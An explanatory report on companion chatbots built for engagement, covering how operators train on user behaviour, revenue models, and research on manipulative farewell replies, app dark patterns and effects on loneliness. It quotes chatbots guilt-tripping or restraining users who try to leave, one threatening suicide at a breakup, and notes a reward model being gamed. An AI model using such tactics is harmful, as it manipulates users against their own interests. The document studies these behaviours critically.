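# Regulating companion chatbots that simulate personal attachment for profit

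## What is a companion chatbot, and how does attachment earn money?

A companion chatbot is an AI system that talks in a human-like way and can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. Companies sell these systems as friends, romantic partners, mentors or confidants. A large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly, generates the words. The operator, the company that makes the chatbot available, adds a name, a manner and often a face to create a character, called the persona. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA made small talk using hand-written rules in 1966, but only language models made it practical to sell a talking character to millions of people. Since 2023, regulators in Italy and the United States have taken an interest because the operator earns more when users grow attached and stay, and also controls the design that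 produces the attachment.

### The products

The analytics firm Appfigures counts an app as a companion app if users can talk with ready-made or user-written characters that have an actual personality (reported in Appetizer Mobile, 2025). Replika's whole product is the relationship between a user and a single companion, whose name and avatar the user chooses. Character.AI offers a huge catalogue of characters, most of them written by other users. Chai works in much the same way, with characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. There are many smaller rivals, and Indicator, a news site, put the number of companion apps in the app stores at almost 500. A 2025 survey cited in *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that 72% of US teenagers had tried a companion chatbot and 52% used one regularly.

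General assistants such as ChatGPT can serve the same purpose. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that people can relate to an AI system because it persists, meaning that it keeps running, remembers past interactions and adapts. An assistant with memory does this whatever its maker sells it for, and a user can ask it to take a name and speak tenderly. Leibo and colleagues distinguish companion AIs by their design, which uses long-term interaction to foster emotional bonds. Drafters of statutory definitions have to decide whether a law should go by a system's design, its marketing or its actual use.

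### How operators build a persona

The operator starts with a base model and usually trains it further on text that suits the product. For the Chai app, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on novels because ordinary conversation data had made it bland (*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, 2023). Meta built the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger from the 70-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3.1 model (Nie, Guan and colleagues, *CharacterFlywheel*, 2026).

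Character instructions are a written description of the character, which the software places before the conversation each time the model produces a reply. At Meta, the model's input consists of the operator's standing instructions, then the character's traits and instructions, then the conversation so far. One model can therefore play any number of characters. On Character.AI, users write much of this description themselves. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of users' posts about the app, describes people who write a paragraph of traits, supply sample dialogue and edit the chatbot's replies, hoping the next one will fit the character better. This work gives them a reason not to switch to another app.

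A language model doesn't remember anything between conversations by itself. To make a persona remember, the operator stores earlier messages, or notes drawn from them, and adds them to the model's input. This often goes wrong. *月入300万美金的“AI版模拟人生”，抢了AI社交产品的饭碗？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu (虎嗅网), lists muddled memories, repeated phrases and lapses of character among the weaknesses of the life-simulation app Enjoy-AI Town.

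An operator can also have the chatbot write first, for instance by scheduling a notification in the persona's voice for a user who has been away for a day. Nie and colleagues document a milder form of this, in which the model sends a picture in the middle of a conversation without being asked. The version that introduced these images also included other changes, and together they raised the paper's measure of how often people used the characters by 2.1%. Operators can also give the persona a voice and an appearance. Character.AI includes voice calls with characters in its subscription, which costs $9.99 a month according to the investment research firm Sacra.

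### Training for engagement

None of these steps determines which of many possible replies the chatbot gives. Operators can determine this by training the chatbot on users' behaviour. Doing so to make users stay longer or return more often is called engagement optimisation.

In March 2023, Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app, published its method for choosing replies that keep users talking. Irvine and colleagues assumed that users who find the replies captivating will talk for longer and come back more often. Paying people to rate replies was slow and expensive, so they relied on users' behaviour instead. They had 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply, and for each they knew how many more messages the user had sent, whether the user had pressed the button for a different reply, and any star rating. They used these records to train a second, much smaller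 model, the reward model, to predict whether a given reply would keep the user talking. When a user wrote to a character, the chatbot generated four candidate replies, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

The team measured the effect with A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives some users the changed product and others the old one. In the longest test, they followed groups of new users for thirty days and compared three reward models with no reward model. Conversation length here means the average number of user messages per session, and day-30 retention means the share of users who were active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

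| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 users in 100 had stayed before, a 30% gain would mean that 13 stayed. The abstract reports a gain in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest gain in the experiments described in the body is about 54%, and the published paper still has a few results marked "X%". The gains in the table are several times their margins of error, so their direction is not in doubt. The reward model that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. An operator can therefore pursue returning users without pursuing long sessions, and a rule that only interrupts long sessions would miss much of what the training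 achieves. Each tenfold increase in training conversations added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, so the operators with the most users can train the most engaging chatbots.

A year later, Chai Research treated engagement as the definition of quality. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) judged chatbots by retention and by the average time each visitor spent. By both measures, a system that randomly chose one of three small models to write each reply beat OpenAI's far larger GPT-3.5, using a fraction of the computing power. The company's recruiting pitch in *CHAI SECURES INVESTMENT* (Chai AI) advertises a model with over 60% better user engagement than GPT-4o and the chance for researchers to run A/B tests on existing users.

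The fullest later disclosure comes from Meta. Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions of their characters between January 2024 and April 2025, and openly state that the goal was to increase engagement "breadth" and "depth". Breadth is how regularly people use the characters during a test week, and depth is the amount of use among those who use them at all. Of the eight versions released to the public, seven outperformed their predecessor in week-long A/B tests, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Unlike Chai, Meta relied mainly on trained annotators, who ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, because it found behavioural signals noisy. It also used predictions of whether a user would write again within ten minutes, or give a thumbs-up, to help select training examples.

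This approach can fail, as it did with version 12. Its replies won 70.7% of comparisons scored by the reward model that Meta had trained on user traffic, but depth fell by 2.9% when real users talked to it. The model had learned to produce replies that scored well rather than replies that kept users engaged, and the team afterwards treated win rates above 65% as a warning. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment also rose from about 45% to 60%, while the share of preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18%. Users may well have preferred this change in tone, but it also means that a persona's warmth depends partly on which measurements its operator chose.

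Other developers have used similar signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot on the heart emojis that users attach to replies, which the team chose partly because they correlate with retention. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week test with about 6,700 users in each group. The share who came back within a week rose by 2.6 percentage points, while total time in conversation did not change. Users also expressed more appreciation and disagreed less. This is the best evidence that optimising for return visits need not increase the time people spend chatting, though three weeks is too short to show the effects on someone who stays for a year.

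The reward models at Chai and Meta scored whatever kept people talking, not affection itself. Training will therefore reinforce simulated attachment, in which the chatbot presents itself as caring for or missing the user, to the extent that it prolongs conversations. Some evidence suggests it does. In the chat logs analysed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They also tended to run longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations among unusually heavy users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months, and people already inclined to keep talking may be the ones who express romantic interest. *When Chatbots Accommodate* notes that platforms rarely disclose what they reward, so the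 number of companion apps that train this way is unknown.

### Where the money comes from

For a subscription business the value of attachment lies in the months a user goes on paying. The key quantity is churn, the share of paying users who cancel in a given month. If churn stays constant, the average subscriber pays for 1 ÷ churn months, so

lifetime revenue per subscriber = monthly price ÷ monthly churn.

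Suppose an app charges $10 a month. If 20% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays five months and pays $50. If the operator reduces this monthly churn to 16%, the average subscriber stays six and a quarter months and pays $62.50, a quarter more, with no new customers or price increase. A warmer persona, a better memory and obstacles to cancelling can all reduce churn.

The formula leaves out costs, which matter for chatbots because every reply uses computing power. An operator's costs therefore rise with every conversation, as PYMNTS points out in *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Suppose computing takes $4 of the $10. The fall in churn then lifts lifetime profit from $30 to $37.50. But if the more attached subscribers talk so much that computing takes $5, lifetime profit is only $31.25, and most of the gain is lost. Under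 a flat subscription, operators therefore profit most from customers who never cancel and don't talk too much.

In-app purchases remove that tension by charging for the relationship as it develops. In Enjoy-AI Town, users buy coins, which pay for gifts that raise a character's intimacy level, and hearts, which unlock story chapters and key interactions. A subscription makes the relationship advance faster. The app took in $3.0 million in the 30 days to November 28, 2026, about 86% of it from the United States. That was almost five times as much as in the previous 30 days, and a year earlier the app was making around $91,000 a month. Revenue kept rising after free coins became harder to earn in August.

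Advertisers pay for attention, so long sessions bring in advertising money. The best figures come from Character.AI, which announced its bankruptcy in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports the chief executive's sworn account of the business to the court. The service had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on it. Revenue in August 2026 was $5.3 million, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. Advertising had brought in $0.5 million in July 2025. The operating loss was $8–9 million a month, and computing made up 45% of costs.

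That is about 44 cents per user per month, or less than one cent per hour of conversation if the two-hour average holds every day. The usage figures may overstate current use because, as Rijo observes, the filing does not say whether they date from before or after the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats. Even so, Character.AI's users spent a lot of time chatting, and the company could not turn enough of that time into income. An operator in that position has a strong incentive to seek more subscribers, purchases or advertising among its existing users.

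Chai is smaller than Character.AI but reports higher revenue. In its 2025 funding announcement, it reported 2 million daily users, average sessions of 90 minutes and annualised revenue of $40 million. It then reported annualised revenue of more than $80 million in an April 2026 press release (Chai AI, 2026) and $100 million in July (Chai AI, 2026), while Character.AI's August revenue implies $64 million a year. Chai's figures are promotional, and annualised revenue multiplies a recent period up to a full year, so a growing business appears to earn more than it has actually taken in.

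Estimates for the whole market are rougher. Appfigures projected that companion apps would bring in more than $120 million in 2025, counting mobile apps only. The market's growth is clearer. Digital Today reported that, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower, in-app revenue from companion apps grew by about 30% in the first quarter of 2026 over the quarter before, faster than for any other kind of generative AI app. Companies that make general assistants now have a similar interest in users' time. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finance chief on the size of the company's advertising business, which is far larger than the entire companion market.

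### What a rule can act on

A legislator who wants to change this business can require the operator to disclose certain facts to users, such as that the chatbot is software or, more ambitiously, that its replies were selected to keep them talking. A disclosure rule leaves the product and the revenue as they are and relies on users to act on what they learn.

A design rule governs how the product behaves. It could forbid a persona from saying that it misses the user, ban unprompted messages to minors, or bar an operator from training on predictions of who will keep chatting. But engagement optimisation works through thousands of small choices between replies, few of which would look objectionable on their own.

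Lawmakers can also restrict how the company earns money and what data it collects. They could ban the sale of faster intimacy, keep advertising out of intimate conversations, require easy cancellation, or restrict the use of chat records as training data. Chai's reward model depended on 50 million such records, so a limit on data collection would constrain the training without anyone having to define which sentences are manipulative.

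## How do companion apps keep users from leaving?

An operator can lose revenue whenever a user ends a conversation, stops opening the app or cancels a subscription. Many of the methods apps use to keep users are dark patterns, designs that benefit the company by leading users into choices they would not otherwise make. Researchers have tested how chatbots reply to a goodbye, inspected apps screen by screen, and interviewed people who had spent months in a relationship with a persona.

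### Replies to a goodbye

Julian De Freitas, who studies marketing at Harvard Business School, chose to study goodbyes because they clearly show that a user wants to leave. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), he points out that a goodbye also gives the app advance notice, which an operator that earns money from engagement will be tempted to use. He circulated a working paper on the research with Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp in 2025, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises it again with an added finding.

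The team found that 11% to 20% of users, depending on the data set, typed an explicit farewell before leaving. The share was much higher after long conversations, and on some apps it exceeded half. Replies to farewells therefore affect a minority of departures, but the most talkative users receive them most often.

For the audit, the team opened new conversations on six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. After the chatbot's fourth reply, they sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the answer. They collected 200 answers per app, 1,200 in all. Two coders sorted the answers by hand, and the analysis used only those they agreed on.

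The coders found manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's answers, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. They found none in Flourish's. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps. Including Flourish lowers it to 31%. The coders distinguished six tactics.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
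| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
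| Coercive restraint | Implies that the user may not leave | "No, you're not going", after a description of grabbing the user's arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Continues as if the user had not said it | The chatbot carries on with the conversation | 3% |

The shares add up to 107%, presumably because some replies combined two tactics. The most common category includes remarks like "You're leaving already?", which friends say to each other without manipulating anyone. Emotional neglect and coercive restraint are harder to excuse, and together they make up at most 13% of all the answers from the five apps. But the chatbots gave these answers after exchanging only a few messages with a new user, so the tactics do not depend on a long relationship.

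The wellness app Flourish did not try to keep the user in any of its 200 replies, which shows that a chatbot can hold a friendly conversation and still let the user leave. This result does not explain why the other apps behave differently. Flourish has a different purpose, and the researchers tested popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so some of the attempts to keep users on those apps may come from how the characters are written.

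### Do these replies work?

The team then ran three online experiments to test whether such replies keep people chatting. After exclusions, about 3,450 US adults took part, slightly more than the 3,300 in the paper's abstract. In the first experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to "Jessie", a companion-style chatbot the team had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. They then chose a ready-made farewell to send. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. The team did not test having Jessie ignore the goodbye. Participants could then end the conversation with a button or go on chatting for up to ten minutes.

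People who received the neutral goodbye sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. All five manipulative replies increased both numbers. The most effective was an appeal to the fear of missing out, in which Jessie wrote that she wanted to say one more thing. People who received it sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds.

The claim that manipulative farewells increase engagement up to 14 times comes from this experiment. The multiple is large because hardly anyone writes anything after a neutral goodbye. The most effective tactic gained 82 seconds and a little over three messages. That could still add up for an operator with millions of users, but the experiment covered a single farewell, and people may stop responding once they have seen the tactic a few times.

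Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty or entertained they had felt when Jessie's reply arrived. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out tactic. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after every tactic, but none of the extra time, which fits people writing a quick retort and leaving. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect of any tactic. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the effects, because participants were randomly assigned to tactics but reported their own feelings afterwards.

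The transcripts support this account. The team read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote at least once more after the manipulative reply. In 75% of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% included a polite answer, such as an offer to come back later. Much of the measured engagement was therefore people trying to end the conversation without being rude. Everyone who received the fear-of-missing-out reply showed curiosity, usually by asking what Jessie wanted to say. A third of those who received the restraint reply objected, and one asked whether the chatbot was threatening them.

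In the second experiment, 1,160 people from a nationally representative sample talked to the chatbot for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The fear-of-missing-out reply worked equally well after both. It did not change enjoyment, but after the longer conversation it raised average curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale. This tactic evidently works without attachment. A plea such as "I need you" probably depends on attachment, so paid participants who have known a chatbot for 15 minutes are the wrong people to test it on. The experiments may therefore underestimate the effect of guilt on someone who has talked to the same persona every night for a year.

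### What manipulation costs the operator

Some participants in the first experiment complained on Reddit that the chatbot had been "clingy" or "possessive", and one said it resembled an abusive former partner. The team therefore tested in a third experiment whether such replies might drive customers away. They showed 1,137 people a short exchange on an invented app and asked whether they would consider quitting it and whether the company should be liable for the reply. The table shows these ratings alongside the results of the first experiment.

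| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) | Perceived liability (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 58 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 64 |
| Coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 76 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 61 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 66 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 76 |

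Replies that used restraint or emotional neglect clearly increased participants' intention to quit and how liable they thought the company was. Replies that appealed to the fear of missing out had no reliable effect on either, although they were by far the most effective at keeping people talking. An operator that dropped only the replies that annoy customers would therefore keep the most effective kind. However, participants were rating a company whose app they had never used, and a stated intention to quit is a poor guide to whether an attached user would cancel.

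In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas says that people are not very good at noticing manipulation when it appeals to the fear of missing out. In his own data, however, participants rated such a reply as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, though they did not hold it against the company. According to the 2026 summary, curiosity is less effective at keeping people in the chat when they perceive an intention to manipulate them. Users who learn to recognise the trick may therefore be able to resist it, but nobody has yet shown that teaching them works outside an experiment.

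### Retention features in the app itself

Buttons, rewards and notifications reach all users, not only those who type a goodbye and get a manipulative reply. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) catalogued these features in five widely used Android apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025, a researcher followed a three-stage script in each app, first creating an account and a character, then trying the free features, and finally buying and cancelling a subscription. The researcher also stayed away for 4 and 25 hours to see how the app would respond. Two other team members independently reviewed the recordings of the second and third stages, marked anything that matched a list of questions, and then compared notes.

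The team recorded 276 dark patterns. Of these, 87 concerned information, such as unclear prices or claims that a character has "infinite" memory. Another 100 concerned how the app presents choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". The remaining 89 did not fit the existing categories. Reviewers disagreed about 23 patterns, often over when an ordinary sales technique becomes manipulative.

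Several features give users a reason to come back every day. Replika, Linky and Paradot give a daily reward in the app's own currency, and Linky displays it on the subscription page, so users who collect it also see the subscription offer. The same three apps assign a level to the user's relationship with a character, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and users had to find at least four settings on two screens to stop them. Four of the five apps did not explain clearly how to unsubscribe.

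Other features combine the sales pitch with simulated attachment. Replika shows the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion responds warmly when the user buys it things. The app also has a diary of what the companion supposedly did and thought while the user was away. When a Paradot user taps to see what a character remembers about them, the app first offers an upgrade.

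The researchers also told each chatbot they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi replied, in part, "I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika and Linky asked why. HiWaifu's character made a mildly reproachful remark and walked away, while Paradot sent only a picture of its character with a blank expression. The researchers tried this once per app, so the results don't show how common such replies are, but they extend the farewell study from ending a chat to cancelling a subscription.

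The counts are a rough measure, because an app with more screens offers more places to find a dark pattern, and a tiny "X" counts as much as a misleading price. The walk-throughs also cover only a new user's experience, not what happens after months of use. Rauh and colleagues also searched almost 14,000 Google Play reviews for complaints about the same features, and the differences between apps roughly matched those in the walk-throughs. This suggests that customers run into these problems too, although the team examined only the 20 closest matches for each app and type of behaviour.

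### Relationships that last for months

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. The relationships had lasted between one month and two years, and most were ongoing. Thirteen participants also searched their chat histories for particular moments, such as a bedtime conversation or something memorable they had done together, and shared screenshots. This let Chen and Hiniker compare what people remembered with some of what the chatbots had written.

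Many of the chatbots pushed the relationship forward by proposing marriage, agreeing with whatever the user felt, or insisting that they were real. They also asked users for care. One woman's companion on the Chinese app Maoxiang asked her repeatedly every morning whether she truly loved him. When a ChatGPT user said he was tired of studying, the chatbot asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

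Leaving could be difficult. A woman who decided to delete Replika after an exam said the farewell conversation made her doubt her decision. When she logged in again years later for the study, the chatbot wrote that it had missed her. When another woman tried to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, it threatened to kill itself. That frightened her enough to put her off such relationships altogether.

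The clearest link to revenue came from a user of the app BIMOBIMO. When she quarrelled with her companion, he would block her, and she had to win him back. These quarrels quickly used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay for more. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it planned this, but it earns money from the quarrels either way.

Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for interface designs that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships, leading users to act in ways that benefit the product rather than themselves. Some examples are older than chatbots. A website may word its "no thanks" button so that declining feels unkind, and a cartoon character in a children's app may urge the child to keep playing. A chatbot can apply such pressure in any conversation and adapt it to what the user has revealed.

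The term usefully covers behaviour that a study of farewells would miss, such as a premature declaration of love. But applying it requires someone to decide whose interests a reply serves. Remembering a user's birthday also appeals to the impulse to maintain a relationship and may reduce churn, yet many users want a companion that does it. Chen and Hiniker recommend that a chatbot accept a breakup gracefully and not escalate intimacy faster than the user does. These recommendations suggest a more workable test for at least part of the problem.

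The study cannot show how common any of this is. It had sixteen volunteers, who chose which excerpts to share, and the researchers had approached some of them because they had posted about their relationships online. Six used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok rather than a dedicated companion app. General assistants therefore also produce clinging language, which makes it harder to attribute all of it to the companion business.

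Attachment can also keep people paying even when the chatbot writes nothing manipulative. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, one user reports renewing a paid plan because losing access "felt unbearable". Another says they could recreate the character on a different service, but it would not feel like the same companion. The operator controls the stored memories and the model behind the persona, so a dissatisfied user cannot simply move the same companion to a competitor.

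Some users feel guilty about leaving. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites Replika users who felt ashamed of "abandoning" a companion by deleting their account or leaving it unused. It suggests that operators could give these relationships a happy ending, and points to the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet from the 1990s. Some well-cared-for Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left home, so the owner could stop playing without feeling that they had let the pet die.

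### Did anyone intend this?

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companion chatbots "are designed to hold onto their users". Their evidence shows what the chatbots wrote and how people experienced it, but not how the chatbots came to write it. Rauh and colleagues use a definition of a dark pattern that avoids this problem because it applies regardless of the designer's intent. It does not settle whether the operator meant to manipulate users or knew that it was doing so.

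Interface features are fairly clearly deliberate. Someone had to program Linky's daily reward and put it on the subscription page, and someone had to add Replika's diary to the menu. Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 instances of an app presenting its character as human, for example by giving it feelings or a job. They traced 67 of these to the interface and 84 to text or images that the model had generated, and could not determine the source of the other 20. So at least 39% of these instances came from deliberate product work.

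A chatbot may say "Please don't leave" because the operator asked for it in the character's instructions, which outsiders usually cannot see. Or the model may be imitating fiction in its training data, in which lovers plead with each other to stay. The character's author may also be responsible. For example, a user wrote the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a figure from a book who had a mental illness. Character.AI chose to offer user-written characters without preventing that reply, but this is different from writing the threat itself.

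Training on users' behaviour could produce replies that delay a goodbye without anyone asking for them. Chai's reward model learned to predict whether a reply would keep the user talking. Suppose such a model scores two replies, a plain goodbye and "before you go, I want to say one more thing". If the app's users behave like the participants in De Freitas's experiment, the second reply will bring in many more messages, and the model will learn to score it higher. The staff who chose the model's goal might never have seen that reply.

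This explanation is plausible, but the audit offers only mixed support for it. Chai, which has published more than most companies about training for engagement, had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five commercial apps. Its methods may have changed between publication and the audit, and its characters may differ from those on PolyBuzz or Talkie. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to assume that more optimisation for engagement always leads to more manipulative farewells.

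*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* also suggests that designers may simply not notice the harm that comes from a companion with no natural ending, because companies that release new versions quickly have little time to observe how people behave late in a relationship. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, similarly says that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, can emerge from training. The review treats risks inferred only from a company's incentives as hypotheses that still need testing.

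De Freitas and his co-authors leave open whether the farewells come from optimisation, developers' instructions or other training, and whether designers know how common they are. The operators' records could show much of this: the instructions given to each character, the scores that reward models assigned to replies after a goodbye, and the results of A/B tests on those replies. Since 2025, the operators of the five apps have also had less excuse for not knowing, because the working paper named their apps and each could repeat the audit by sending a few hundred goodbyes to its own chatbot.

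## What does attachment to a chatbot do to its users?

A tactic that keeps someone chatting longer does not necessarily injure them. US law treats a practice as unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Anyone who wants to restrict companion chatbots as unfair therefore has to show harm and weigh it against the chatbots' benefits. Researchers have run randomised trials lasting from 15 minutes to six weeks, followed users for a year, and studied what happened when an operator abruptly changed its product.

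### Short-term relief from loneliness

The best evidence of a benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, online participants spent 15 minutes talking to a companion-style chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. They rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and afterwards.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
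|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot helped about as much as the person did, even though participants knew they were talking to software. The drop after YouTube could be due to chance. The groups are small because half of the 601 recruits failed a comprehension check, but the results held when the team included those people. The human partner was a stranger doing the same paid task, so the experiment doesn't compare the chatbot with a friend.

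The team then ran a week-long version, in which 314 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes every day and 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Average loneliness fell from 36.6 to 30.7 over a session. This is a small effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread). The relief seems to have faded by the next day. Chatbot users began their sessions at an average of 36.6, no better than the control group, which averaged 37, 35 and 33 on the second, third and fifth days.

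Another experiment, with 1,381 people, tested why chatbots relieve loneliness. A caring persona reduced loneliness by 8.7 points. The same language model reduced it by 2.1 points when instructed to behave as a formal assistant, and a version that would only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion had no effect. Most of the difference came from how much users felt heard. The warmth that helps operators keep their customers therefore also comforts those customers, and a rule that removed it would remove much of this benefit.

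The Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes De Freitas and his co-authors as cautiously claiming a reduction in momentary loneliness "at least at the time scales of a day and a week".

### Trials lasting several weeks

In most of the trials, people who used a companion for weeks ended up no less lonely than people who did not, which suggests that these moments of relief don't add up. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive chatbot or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

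The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions. A commercial companion with a good memory might have done better. But the students' meeting cannot explain why the chatbot did no better than a one-sentence journal. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also found that a companion chatbot had no overall effect among 183 participants. Its control group played word games such as Wordle for 21 days.

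The exception is a six-week trial of Flourish, the wellness app that, in the farewell audit, did not try to stop users from leaving. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave some of 486 students access to the app and put the rest on a waiting list. Loneliness fell slightly faster among those with the app, and their sense of belonging grew, while depression, anxiety and stress did not change. Flourish prompts its users to contact other people, for example by paying someone a compliment, so these results may not apply to an app that sells a chatbot's companionship. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and De Freitas advises the company and holds shares in it, an interest that also bears on his farewell audit.

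In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also met people in person more often. Two weeks after the block ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. These effects are small, and the participants knew which group they were in. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), which could have skewed the comparison.

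About 84% of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said that during the block they asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. If chatbots crowd out human contact in this way, they can do so without expressing affection, so a ban on simulated attachment would not prevent it.

Flattering chatbots may make human company less appealing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to four groups. Three groups discussed personal problems with a flattering, a challenging or a neutral chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks, and the fourth had no chatbot. The title gives the main finding. The researchers chose problems in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship, so the result applies best to conversations where a friend might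 have disagreed.

### Liking a chatbot and wanting more of it

People can keep wanting something after they start to enjoy it less, a common sign of dependence. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot that seeks a relationship has this effect. They used a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to push its replies in a chosen direction. By adding different amounts of it, they made five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to one that expressed emotions and talked about its supposed life. Users could not easily talk the model out of this behaviour, whereas they sometimes can when it comes from written instructions.

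For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal matters or politics. The table shows how much higher the relationship-seeking versions scored than the relationship-avoiding ones, on 100-point scales.

| What participants reported | Difference in points |
|---|---|
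| The chatbot is engaging | +7.4 |
| The chatbot is likeable | +5.4 |
| The chatbot is helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

These averages combine trends that moved in opposite directions. The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Participants also felt less understood as the month went on. Sadness at the end of conversations grew in all groups, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of that increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations, so the increase partly reflects the end of the study.

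Kirk and colleagues also looked at individual participants and found that about 23% grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less. Among people given a relationship-seeking version, there was one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people. Among those who also discussed personal matters, there was one extra case for every 11, compared with people who had neither the relationship-seeking version nor personal conversations. The researchers call this pattern a signal of dependency formation, but it is a combination of trends in questionnaire answers, not a diagnosis.

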